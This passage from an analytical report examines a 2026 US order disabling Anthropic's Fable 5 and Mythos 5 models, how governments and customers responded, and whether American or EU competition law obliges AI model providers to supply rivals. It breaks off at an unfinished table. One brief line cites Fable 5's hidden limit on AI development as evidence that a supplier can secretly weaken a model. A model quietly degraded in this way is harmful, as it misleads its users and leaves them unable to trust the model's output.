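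Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have rebuilt their work around it. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint by Al Carns, a British MP, that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost the model. They had lost it, but most could go back to what they were using the previous Monday. The same order a year after release would have done far more harm. Organisations that needed Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems were worse off from the start, because no other model was as good at it.

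### How other governments responded

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added (Gillies and Ma (2026), *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that the European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory". The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) for public buyers to prefer European suppliers and for Europe to build its own frontier models.

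Some of the policies that commentators linked to the shutdown came before it. The European Commission published its package on technological sovereignty on 3 June, and Canada launched its $2.3 billion AI strategy on 4 June, as The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* notes. The order gave the Commission and Canada a vivid argument for plans they already had. The European plans are also weaker than the speeches suggest, because only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement under the Commission's proposal.

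In Britain the order exposed a disagreement about what sovereignty means. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister said Britain was investing £1.6 billion and aimed to control technologies that other countries can't do without, such as new kinds of chip, on the theory that a country with something to withhold is less likely to be cut off. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed instead that the institute train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", though a model trained for that sum would not have replaced Mythos 5. Three weeks later the House of Commons science committee criticised the government's approach, and its chair, Chi Onwurah, said leverage might not be enough (Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*). Her doubt is reasonable,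 because leverage works best against a government that weighs the consequences first, and this order went out within days of the model's release without an interagency review.

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order was probably a response to a security problem and should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost the models too, which supports his reading. The motive matters for judging how likely another order is, but a British hospital that loses its model is in the same position whatever the motive.

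There is little evidence that anyone moved to a domestic or open-weight model because of the order. Gordon's *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026) reports that shares in the Chinese developer Z.ai rose more than 30 per cent on the following Monday, after it released the open-weight GLM-5.2. Chinese models also held the top four places on OpenRouter, but they had got there during the week that ended with the order, and Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* attributes their growth to businesses trying to cut costs. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing software from the American company Palantir with a French product (German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*), though nothing connects that decision to Fable 5. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, which would have replaced one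 American supplier with another. Ten days later, OpenAI was limiting access to its new model at the US government's request.

### Restrictions that companies set themselves

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, including Hong Kong. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another place it doesn't supply. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever they operate.

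Anthropic's rule and the June order restricted different customers. Anthropic bars an American subsidiary of a Chinese company even if all its staff are American, but the order did not cover such a company. The order did bar British hospitals, which Anthropic accepts as customers. Ownership is much easier to check than nationality, because a provider can ask for company documents once, when the customer opens an account. Even so, determined buyers can get around the rule, as Anthropic's allegations about tens of thousands of fake accounts suggest.

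Under the ownership rule, startups face a risk like the one Windsurf faced when OpenAI tried to buy it. If the contract-review company sold a 60 per cent stake to a Chinese investor, it would lose Claude even if its product, staff and place of business stayed the same.

### The Pentagon as a dependent customer

The US government was also worried about its own dependence on Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted the right to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which required the armed forces to stop using Claude and barred contractors from using it in government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

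On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development showed that the argument has substance. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that can secretly weaken a model, even if it trusts the supplier's current managers.

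But every company that sells access to a closed model has similar power over it, so the argument doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The two rulings are less contradictory than they look, because a security risk can be real even when officials act on it to punish a critic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

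A European defence ministry could apply the majority's reasoning to every American model. It would also worry that the US government can give orders to the supplier.

### What would have protected the customer?

Governments and companies usually consider three remedies, which protect against different risks: running a foreign model in a local data centre, buying from a domestic developer, or holding a model's weights.

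| What goes wrong | Foreign model in a local data centre | Domestic developer's API | Weights that the customer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign government orders the developer to stop | Little protection | Good, if chips and cloud are also out of that government's reach | Good for the current copy, but new versions may not come |
| The developer bars customers by nationality or ownership | None | Depends on the developer's rules | Good, within the licence |
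| The developer changes or limits the model | None | None | Good against later changes, none against what training put there |
| The customer's own government bans the supplier | None | None | None, if the ban covers the model |

Of these remedies, politicians most favour local data centres, which are the least useful against a cut-off. Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through their own management software and could disable the servers from abroad. The French AI and Digital Council reached the same conclusion about hosting in France, although it thought the data centres might give France some leverage in negotiations.

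Buying from a domestic developer would have helped a French customer in June, since an American order doesn't bind Mistral, the French AI company. But Mistral's models lagged behind the American ones, and a domestic supplier can still impose its own conditions, as the Pentagon's American supplier did.

Holding a model's weights gives the most protection, but export law makes the best weights hard to get. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. If a British bank asked Anthropic for a private copy of Fable 5 as insurance, Commerce would therefore have its strongest legal claim to block the transfer, even if Anthropic agreed to it. In practice, the bank would have to use an open-weight model, most likely a Chinese one.

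For ordinary work, a company that had already downloaded and tested GLM-5.2 might have had a fallback almost as good as Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic's own customers fell back on in June. Politis reports that GLM-5.2 came within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 on an important test of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could have switched it off. But there was nothing comparable to download for a bank that wanted to use Mythos 5 to find holes in its defences before criminals did.

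## Does American antitrust law oblige a model provider to supply a rival?

If a model provider cut off a coding company's access, the company could ask an American court to restore it, but under current law it would very probably lose. None of the big providers clearly has a monopoly, and American courts let even a monopolist refuse to sell to its competitors. The main exception is a narrow one for refusals that make business sense only as a way to destroy a rival.

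### Monopoly power and the freedom to refuse

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law at the centre of American antitrust, forbids a firm to "monopolize" a market or attempt to do so. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant has monopoly power in a definable market and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals, since a firm may lawfully win a monopoly with a better product or by luck. Charging monopoly prices is also legal. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) (*Trinko*), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the chance to charge such prices encourages firms to take risks.

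Courts infer monopoly power mainly from market share. They typically require more than 70 per cent and almost never find a monopoly below 50, according to the antitrust lawyer John Taladay's *Essential Digital Facilities* (CPI Antitrust Chronicle, 2023). Farella Braun + Martel's *How Antitrust and Unfair Competition Laws Affect Platform Providers' Relationships With ISVs* puts the floor at 65 per cent. Menlo gave Anthropic 40 per cent of enterprise spending in 2025, while Andreessen Horowitz's survey gave OpenAI about 56 per cent among very large companies. Only the second figure falls in the disputed range between 50 and 70 per cent, and OpenAI could cite Menlo's figures in court to challenge it.

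The other obstacle is a company's freedom to choose its customers, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Colgate* in 1919. A customer that has been cut off can rely only on exceptions to that freedom.

### Bridges, power lines and telephone calls

In *Terminal Railroad* (1912), the Supreme Court required a group of railway companies that controlled the bridges across the Mississippi at St Louis to let competing railways use them. Lawyers often cite the case as the origin of the essential facilities doctrine, the theory that a monopolist must share an input that rivals need and cannot reproduce. But the owners were acting together, and the Court later treated that as the important fact. Agreements among competitors are more dangerous than one firm's decision, and the remedy is simpler, because a court can order the group to admit the outsider on the same terms as its members.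 Cursor could cite this case if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to stop supplying it, but the case would help much less if one of them stopped on its own.

*Otter Tail* (1973) did involve a single firm, Otter Tail Power, which sold electricity to towns in the Midwest. When some of the towns wanted to set up their own systems, the company refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry other suppliers' power over its lines. It argued that it needed the lines for its own customers. The Court found no engineering obstacle and concluded that the refusals were "solely to prevent municipal power systems from eroding its monopolistic position", as the U.S. Department of Justice recounts.

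In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a new long-distance telephone company needed connections to AT&T's local networks, because a call from Chicago to New York is useless if it can't reach the telephone at the other end. AT&T refused some of those connections. A federal appeals court held the refusal illegal and set out four elements for an essential facilities claim:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
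2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

Some other appeals courts have adopted this test, and they set a high standard for "essential". An input that is merely very useful doesn't qualify. Taladay cites a ruling that a facility is essential only if controlling it gives the owner the power to eliminate competition in the market where the rival sells.

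### The ski pass

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the case that most resembles a supplier dropping a customer. One company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint pass for all four. The larger company demanded a bigger share of the proceeds and then cancelled the pass.

Highlands tried to rebuild the joint pass by offering to buy the larger company's lift tickets at full retail price and bundle them with its own, but the larger company refused to sell. Highlands then gave skiers vouchers that could be exchanged for tickets at full value, and the larger company refused those too. Skiers kept buying the larger company's three-area pass and visited Highlands much less.

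The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict for Highlands. The defendant gave up revenue by turning away customers who offered its own asking price, and the jury could reasonably conclude that it expected to recover the money once Highlands was weaker.

### What *Trinko* and *linkLine* left standing

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to share its local telephone network in New York with rivals. After rivals complained that Verizon was filling their orders late or not at all, regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the rivals. A law firm that bought its telephone service from one of those rivals then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Trinko*.

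The Court called *Aspen Skiing* a case "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and distinguished it on three grounds. Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, so its reluctance was not a departure from past practice. The law required it to sell to rivals at a price based on cost, so it was not turning down its own retail price. And Verizon did not offer anyone else the parts of its network that rivals wanted.

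It also gave three reasons for caution about forced sharing in general: it may discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing; it makes judges set prices and terms, which they do badly; and it makes competitors negotiate, which may help them collude.

The Court said that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and didn't need to decide whether to. Lower courts can therefore still apply MCI's four elements, but without the Supreme Court's endorsement and with its warnings in mind. The Court added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already compel sharing. No American regulator can now order Anthropic to supply Cursor, so this limit doesn't yet affect model providers. If Congress created such a power, it would probably also weaken essential facilities claims.

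In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), independent internet providers bought broadband connections wholesale from a telephone company that also sold broadband to households. They alleged a margin squeeze, meaning that the gap between the company's wholesale and retail prices was too small for them to survive. The Supreme Court ruled that a firm with no antitrust duty to sell at wholesale has no duty to set a wholesale price that leaves its rivals a profit, so the squeeze is lawful if the retail price is also lawful.

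In the earlier example, a provider charges 60 for access and 80 for its own coding tool, and a rival that buys access loses 5 per customer. Under *linkLine*, the rival has to show either that the provider was legally bound to supply it or that the provider's own tool is priced below cost. The tool costs the provider 55 (30 for the model and 25 for the rest), so a price of 80 would not support a predatory pricing claim. At a price of 50, the provider would lose 5 on every sale and the rival might have a claim, but it would still have to show that the provider was likely to recover those losses later. It would therefore matter in court whether a flat monthly subscription to Claude Code covers its costs, but not whether it leaves Cursor room to make a profit.

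### Facebook's API

The closest precedent for cutting off software developers is the states' case against Facebook. Facebook had encouraged outside developers to connect their apps to its network through APIs. One of these, Find Friends, let people using another app see which of their Facebook friends also used that app. In 2013 Facebook adopted a policy against apps that replicated its core functions, and over the next two years it cut off several, including Voxer, MessageMe and Path. Those apps lost features overnight, and the states said some were left "broken or buggy".

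The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *NY v. Facebook decision* (2021) dismissed the claim. Drawing on *Aspen Skiing* and the cases since, it set out three requirements for an illegal refusal to deal:

1. The monopolist and the rival had an earlier course of dealing that was voluntary and presumably profitable.
2. The monopolist still sells the same product to similar customers.
3. The monopolist gave up short-term profit, and the only conceivable reason was to gain more later by excluding competition.

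A general policy of not supplying competitors was therefore legal. Facebook also acted legally when it blocked Vine, a video app, within hours of Vine's launch, because it had never supplied Vine. The court accepted that cutting off existing partners might have been illegal, but the last cutoff was in 2015 and the states did not sue until 2020. By then most of the apps had disappeared, so an order to reconnect them would have achieved nothing.

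The appeals court was even less sympathetic. In *State of New York, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), the D.C. Circuit called the lawsuit "not only odd, but old" and noted that the seven apps in question were a tiny fraction of the more than 10 million that had connected to Facebook. The court treated Facebook's alleged degrading of rivals' access as a refusal to deal on the terms the rivals preferred, and so as no more illegal than a complete refusal. A toolmaker would get the same answer if a model provider quietly slowed its requests.

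Developers paid nothing to use Facebook's API, so it is hard to say what Facebook gave up by cutting one off. A model provider sells tokens at published prices and loses visible revenue when it drops a large customer. That difference helps a plaintiff by making the first two requirements easy to meet and half of the third plausible. Facebook's case also shows the risk of waiting to sue. The time limit for antitrust damages is four years, so a claim over Windsurf's cut-off would expire in June 2029.

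### Windsurf and Cursor, element by element

The table applies both tests. The first four rows are MCI's elements, and the last three are the requirements from the Facebook case, which also presupposes monopoly power.

| Element | Windsurf and Anthropic, 2025 | Cursor and OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is a monopolist | Probably not | No |
| The rival can't duplicate the input | Doubtful: it couldn't build one but could buy others | No: its owner makes Grok |
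| Denial | Mostly, for about six weeks | Mainly a threat, plus a delay in getting Astra |
| Supply was feasible | Disputed, because Anthropic said it was short of computing power | Yes |
| Earlier profitable dealing | Yes, presumably | Yes, for nearly four years |
| Same product on sale to similar customers | Yes, including Cursor | Yes, unless SpaceX's ownership makes Cursor different |
| No conceivable reason except exclusion | Fails | Fails |

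Windsurf's claim would fail first on monopoly power. Its lawyers would try to define the market narrowly, perhaps as models good enough for professional programming, or even as Claude alone. They could point out that some users left when Windsurf lost Claude, which is evidence that programmers liked Claude. But a court would ask whether enough of them would switch to GPT or Gemini if Anthropic raised its price, and Windsurf's other users kept using it with other models.

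The market for coding tools doesn't suggest that Anthropic could eliminate its rivals there either. Brookings cites an estimate from CB Insights, a data company, that Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot together held over 70 per cent of the market in early 2026, split roughly equally, or about a quarter each.

The second element depends on what a rival has to duplicate. If it has to reproduce Claude itself, hardly any application company could, and the element is met. But the test in *MCI* is whether duplication is practical or reasonable, and a court would surely count the availability of a comparable model from another supplier against the rival. Cursor has the weaker claim here, since it already offered Grok 4.5 and said that little of its traffic went to OpenAI's models.

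Denial and feasibility matter less, although Windsurf could make a decent case on both. Anthropic had been supplying it, so the technical connection already worked. The main dispute would be over computing power. A provider that has run out of it can't serve everyone, but *Otter Tail* suggests that a judge would look for evidence of the shortage before accepting it as a defense.

That evidence would also bear on the last requirement. If Anthropic could sell every token it could produce, dropping Windsurf would have cost it nothing, because another customer would have bought the capacity at the same price. But if it had idle computers, turning away Windsurf, which said it was willing to pay, would look much like refusing Highlands' money for lift tickets.

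Anthropic could still point to Jared Kaplan's explanation that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's reading of the law, this is closer to a defence than an admission, because wanting to avoid helping a competitor is not enough for liability. The State of AI notes that Anthropic also kept supplying Cursor, a much bigger rival to Claude Code. This is evidence against an intent to exclude other coding tools.

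OpenAI's sacrifice was much clearer, since it had expected Cursor to bring in over $1 billion a year. But OpenAI had an obvious reason other than excluding a rival, since it feared that SpaceX would break its terms of service. It is debatable whether that fear justified a complete cut-off, particularly as the two companies later agreed on protections that let supply continue. Under the American test, however, a conceivable reason is enough, even if a milder measure would have worked.

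### What would change the result

A plaintiff would need a quite different market. Suppose one provider makes 75 per cent of all sales of models for programming, the best alternative is two years behind, and the provider has spare computing power. It keeps selling to banks and law firms but ends its contracts with every independent coding tool, including those that offer to pay the full list price and accept any safeguard it asks for. Its staff write in internal emails that the toolmakers will be bankrupt by Christmas. Even a sceptical court would probably find that both tests were met.

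Remove the spare computing power and the case becomes doubtful. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, works through a similar problem one layer down, with Microsoft as an imagined monopolist in cloud computing:

- Microsoft cuts off every AI developer except OpenAI although it has capacity to spare. The plaintiffs should win easily.
- Microsoft takes the capacity for its own AI division, whose model improves a lot. Microsoft should win easily.
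- Microsoft takes the capacity and its model barely improves. This is the hard case, and Microsoft probably wins it, because improving the model was still a conceivable reason.

A provider that moved computing power from Cursor to Claude Code would be in the second or third position. While computing power is scarce, nearly every provider can use this defence, and outsiders can't easily check it.

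Chips come closer than models to meeting the first element, because Nvidia dominates its market in a way that no model developer does. Jing, who worked on a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into the AI industry, considers whether Nvidia could break the law by favouring the AI companies in which it has invested. Jing found no public evidence that Nvidia has favoured them, and thinks *Trinko* would make a case hard to win.

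A model provider would take a greater legal risk by interfering with its customers' use of other suppliers than by refusing to supply a rival. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), a newspaper that dominated advertising in an Ohio town refused to sell space to anyone who also advertised on the new local radio station. The Supreme Court found this illegal. A dominant provider would be doing much the same thing if it let toolmakers have its model only if they stopped offering GPT and Gemini, and it could not rely on the freedom to refuse rivals. The states made this argument against Facebook and failed, because its 2011 policy restricted only what apps inside Facebook could link to and left developers free to build for other networks.

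### Hovenkamp's two kinds of refusal

Hovenkamp (2022), in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, argues that courts are wrong to treat all refusals to deal alike. He imagines a company that has spent heavily on satellites and is the only source of fast internet access in rural areas. If it refuses to let would-be competitors sell internet access over its satellites, he calls this a primary refusal, because it protects the company's existing monopoly. If the company also sells internet telephone calls and blocks every rival calling service from its network, he calls this a secondary refusal, because it extends the monopoly into a neighbouring market where there was plenty of competition.

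He would usually leave primary refusals alone. The company might never have launched the satellites if it had expected to share them with direct competitors, and patent law lets an inventor keep rivals out for the same reason. Antitrust courts are badly placed to balance competition against investment, so they should step in only where the owner has no right to exclude under another body of law, such as regulation.

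A secondary refusal is different because the company would keep its satellite monopoly, and the profits from it, even if it had to carry other firms' calls. The harm resembles tying, in which a monopolist makes customers who want one product take another as well. Hovenkamp would therefore judge secondary refusals much as courts already judge ties. A plaintiff would have to show that the refusal shut rivals out of an appreciable part of the neighbouring market, but would no longer have to prove that the monopolist's conduct made no sense except as a way to exclude rivals.

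The distinction works well for the contract-review company, which sells legal software and does not want to sell a model. A cut-off by Anthropic would be a secondary refusal. When Anthropic stopped OpenAI from using Claude to test GPT-5, it was refusing a direct competitor in models. Windsurf and Cursor are harder to classify. Each sold a coding tool, but one was about to join a model developer and the other already had. A provider could describe either cut-off as protecting its model, and a plaintiff could describe it as an attack on a rival tool. A court would have to consider what the customer was likely to do with the model's answers.

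Hovenkamp's rule would still require a monopoly, so it would not help Windsurf or Cursor. It would matter if one provider pulled far ahead of the others. Current law would then let that provider choose which application companies survived, as long as it could give a reason for refusing to supply the rest.

### The case for the narrow rule

Defenders of the present law can accept that refusing to supply a rival can hurt competition. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia acknowledged this, but argued that a duty to share would hurt competition more, partly because small firms would have less reason to build their own products if they could demand the use of a larger rival's. Cursor's history offers some support for this argument, because a guaranteed supply of Claude and GPT would have made it less urgent to develop Composer.

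Taladay objects to reviving the essential facilities doctrine because the owner paid for the facility and the rival did not. He thinks a law that makes the owner share should apply only in exceptional circumstances. Thomas Nachbar's criticism, in the same CPI Antitrust Chronicle collection, seems to me the better one. He argues that calling something essential distracts a court from asking what the monopolist did wrong. He would keep sharing as a possible remedy but drop it as a theory of liability.

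Nikolas Guggenberger, by contrast, argues in that collection that fears about judicial error and unworkable remedies rest largely on myths. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticises the Supreme Court for deferring to monopolists and disparaging doctrines it had endorsed a decade earlier. The investment argument is weaker for secondary refusals, because a provider forced to sell tokens to a toolmaker at list price still earns its normal return on the model.

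Price is the harder problem. In the earlier example, a provider with a duty to sell could comply by charging 60 for access, and the toolmaker would still lose money. A judge would then have to set the price, or at least compare it with what other customers pay. Published price lists make that comparison easier than it was for Verizon's network, but large customers negotiate discounts, and a promise of tokens is of little use without guaranteed capacity and speed. Hovenkamp is more persuasive about which refusals deserve scrutiny, but his opponents are right that a court which orders supply may have to supervise it for years.

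### Other routes to court

Some plaintiffs get around the need to show that the defendant has a large market share by arguing that the defendant's customers are locked in. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), independent repair firms complained that Kodak would no longer sell them parts for its machines. Kodak had many competitors in machines, but the Supreme Court held that a single brand's parts and service could still be a market, because a customer who has already bought an expensive Kodak machine can't fit it with another company's parts.

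According to Farella Braun + Martel, such a claim now requires two related markets, with illegal conduct in the second, called the aftermarket. The defendant's power in the aftermarket must come from its relationship with customers in the first market. Something must also have stopped customers from realising, when they made their first choice, that it would limit their later ones.

The last requirement is hard for API customers to meet, because their contracts openly allow the provider to change prices and end the service. Fine-tuning fits the Kodak case better, because a customer can't take its private variant elsewhere. If the provider multiplied the price of running such variants, the customer would be in roughly the position of Kodak's customers. It would have to show that it could not have foreseen the increase, and that using its training examples to fine-tune another model was a poor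 substitute.

The Federal Trade Commission has a separate power to act against "unfair methods of competition", which can cover conduct that the Sherman Act does not. The agency took a broad view of this power in a 2022 policy statement, but Bilal Sayyed, writing in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle, thought the statement inconsistent with four decades of antitrust law and doubted that it would last. Customers can't bring these cases themselves and have to persuade the agency to act. A startup given five days' notice would lose access to Claude long before any investigation began.

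State law may offer a quicker remedy. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, conduct can be unfair if it violates the "policy or spirit" of antitrust law, even if it doesn't break the letter of it. Farella Braun + Martel reports that courts have temporarily stopped platforms from cutting companies off, citing *hiQ v. LinkedIn* and *PeopleBrowsr v. Twitter*. Those disputes concerned access to data and usually involved other claims, such as interference with contracts, so they don't establish a right to buy a model. But a temporary order only needs to last until the customer can arrange another supply. In Windsurf's case, a six-week order would have covered the whole gap.

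## Does European law oblige a model provider to supply a rival?

A coding company that lost access to a provider's model would have a better case under European law than under American law, but it would probably still lose at present. European competition law restricts a refusal to supply only if the supplier is dominant, and no model provider clearly is. A dominant provider would have much less freedom to turn rivals away in Europe than in the United States. In 2025 the EU's highest court made it easier to demand access to platforms that their owners built for other companies to use, and a model API looks very much like such a platform.

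### Dominance under Article 102

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. A company is dominant if it has enough market power to act largely independently of its competitors and customers. Dominance is legal, but a dominant company has what the courts call a "special responsibility" and may compete only "on the merits", for example by making a better product. The European Commission and national authorities enforce the rule, and a company harmed by an abuse can sue in a national court.

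European courts generally presume dominance at a market share of 50 per cent, and the Commission considers it unlikely below 40 per cent. Both thresholds are lower than the American ones, so Menlo's estimate for Anthropic (40 per cent) and Andreessen Horowitz's for OpenAI (56 per cent) would matter more to a European regulator than to an American judge. However, neither survey measured market shares in Europe, and they disagree about which company leads. OpenAI's share also fell steeply in Menlo's figures, which is hard to reconcile with the power to ignore competitors.

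A regulator can also consider factors that market shares leave out. Zapata Sevilla (2024), in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, lists access to data and the ability to lower a service's quality. He thought it too early to say who, if anyone, was dominant in general-purpose models, so he assumed dominance to examine when a refusal to supply counts as abuse.

### The strict conditions

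The Court of Justice developed its conditions in disputes about products much simpler than AI. In *Magill* (1995), three broadcasters each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and used copyright to stop an Irish publisher from printing one guide to all of them. The Court upheld an order to license the listings. Nobody could make a complete guide without them, and viewers wanted one, but the broadcasters didn't offer it.

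In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted a larger rival to deliver its paper to subscribers' homes. The Court turned this into a general test. A dominant firm has to supply a rival if:

1. the input is indispensable to the rival's business;
2. refusing it would probably eliminate all competition from that rival; and
3. the refusal has no objective justification.

Bronner lost its case. The Court held that it could sell newspapers by post and through shops and kiosks, even if these were less convenient. Bronner was too small to afford a delivery network, but that wasn't enough. It would have had to show that a second network was uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as its rival.

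That last point would defeat most claims against model providers. The contract-review company can't train a frontier model, but under *Bronner* a court would ask whether a company of Anthropic's size could, and several companies of that size have done so.

*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting sales of medicines. Drug companies had organised their work around it, and its owner refused to license it to a competitor. The Court confirmed a fourth condition for intellectual property, that the rival must intend to offer a new product for which there is demand, rather than a copy of the owner's. A coding tool that closely resembled Claude Code would have difficulty meeting this condition. It is debatable whether the condition would apply, though, because an API customer buys answers and doesn't need a licence to copy the model.

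Microsoft then lost a case it might have won under a literal reading of these conditions. It had refused to give makers of server software the information they needed to work smoothly with Windows. In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, found the information indispensable because rivals' other ways to connect did not put them on an equal footing with Microsoft. The Court required only that the refusal threaten all *effective* competition, and it accepted harm to technical development in place of harm to a specific new product.

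The difference matters for AI. If any workable alternative defeats a claim, as in *Bronner*, then the availability of GPT or Gemini defeats a claim for access to Claude. If the alternative must put the rival on an equal footing, a toolmaker could argue that its users won't accept the second-best model when the provider's own tool has the best one.

### Unfair terms and unequal treatment

The courts have also narrowed the reach of *Bronner* by deciding that many disputes about access are not refusals to supply. Slovak Telekom had a legal duty to open its telephone lines to competitors, but offered them unfair terms. In 2021 the Court held that the Commission didn't have to prove that the lines were indispensable. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* (Fahraeus and Preti, 2026) explains that correcting the terms of access a company has already granted restricts its freedom of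 contract less than forcing it to grant access.

The Court had taken a similar view of margin squeezes in *TeliaSonera* (2011). In the earlier example of a squeeze, the provider's own application team would also lose money if it had to pay what the rival pays for the model. That is the important fact for a European court, because it means the prices would exclude a competitor as efficient as the provider itself. American law would allow these prices, but a dominant provider charging them could be breaking European law even though its own tool makes a profit and the rival could buy another model.

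Google had roughly 90 per cent of the search market when it displayed its own price-comparison service prominently and pushed rival services down the page. The Court upheld the Commission's decision against it in *Google Shopping* (2024), again without requiring proof of indispensability. The same rule might apply to a dominant model provider that gave its own coding tool faster answers or earlier access to new models. An American appeals court treated that kind of discrimination as a lawful refusal to deal.

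None of these cases gave a right of access to a company that had never had access. In a 2023 case about Lithuania's railways, quoted in Network Law Review's *Competition Stories*, the Court described the remaining scope of *Bronner*. Its conditions are meant for infrastructure that a dominant firm owns and has developed with its own money for its own business. Lawyers for a company seeking access would ask whether the conditions also apply to infrastructure developed for someone else's business.

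### Android Auto

In 2018, Enel, an Italian energy company, launched JuicePass, an app to help drivers find and book charging stations. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows smartphone apps on a car's screen. Google refused because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later cited safety and limited resources. Two navigation apps, Google Maps and Waze, did run on Android Auto, and Google owned both. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

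The Italian court hearing Google's appeal asked the Court of Justice whether a platform can be indispensable merely because it makes an app more convenient. According to Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025), the Court changed the question to whether Enel had to prove indispensability at all. Fahraeus and Preti suspect it did so because Enel would have lost on the original question, since drivers could use JuicePass on their phones.

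In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU decided that *Bronner* does not apply to a platform whose owner developed it "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it". Refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse if access would make the rival's app more attractive to consumers, even if the app can survive without it. An owner that built its platform for outsiders has already chosen to do business with them, so an order to admit one more doesn't disrupt its business model. The owner can't defend a refusal by showing that the rival kept growing, because the rival might have grown faster with access.

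The owner can still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it is technically impossible. Otherwise the owner has to do the necessary work within a reasonable time, and may charge a fair price for it. In October 2025 the Italian court upheld the decision against Google, apart from a recalculation of the fine. The court relied partly on an internal document suggesting that Google had kept JuicePass out as a matter of policy, not for safety.

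Fahraeus and Preti think the Court went too far. In *Slovak Telekom* and *Google Shopping*, the dominant firm was already dealing with the competitors, whereas Google had never given JuicePass access. Investors may be less willing to fund a risky platform if any competitor can later demand to use it. Fahraeus and Preti also doubt that one can sort platforms by their original purpose, since the first iPhone did not run other companies' apps. Almost every successful platform now depends on outsiders, so the exception could leave *Bronner* applying to few cases in digital markets.

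### Is a model API built for third parties?

On the kind of evidence the Court considered for Android Auto, a model API seems clearly to be a platform made for outsiders. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API in 2020, more than two years before it launched ChatGPT. Providers publish price lists and instructions for developers, and thousands of organisations use OpenAI's API heavily. Anthropic's ban on competing products would not necessarily help it, because Google also restricted the kinds of app that Android Auto accepted, and the Court still treated Android Auto as a platform made for outsiders.

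A provider could argue that it built the model for its own use and only the API for outsiders. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude in its own applications and research, and would have trained it even without outside customers. Google made a similar argument in Italy, claiming that Android was open but Android Auto was closed. The Italian court rejected this because Google had let at least one outside app, Kakao, onto Android Auto. A provider that has sold the same model to thousands of companies would find the argument harder to make.

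A better objection is that a model API is not a platform in the usual sense. Android Auto connects apps to drivers, and becomes more useful to each group as the other grows. A toolmaker that buys tokens from Anthropic has to find its own customers, because the tokens don't give it access to Anthropic's users. In that respect tokens are an input, like electricity. But Fahraeus and Preti, who would like to confine the Android Auto judgment to digital platforms, concede that its central paragraphs refer to infrastructure in general. A court could therefore apply it to a model without deciding whether a model is a platform.

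If so, the conduct of a dominant provider would fall under different tests depending on how it treated its customers:

| What the dominant provider does | Must the rival prove indispensability? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
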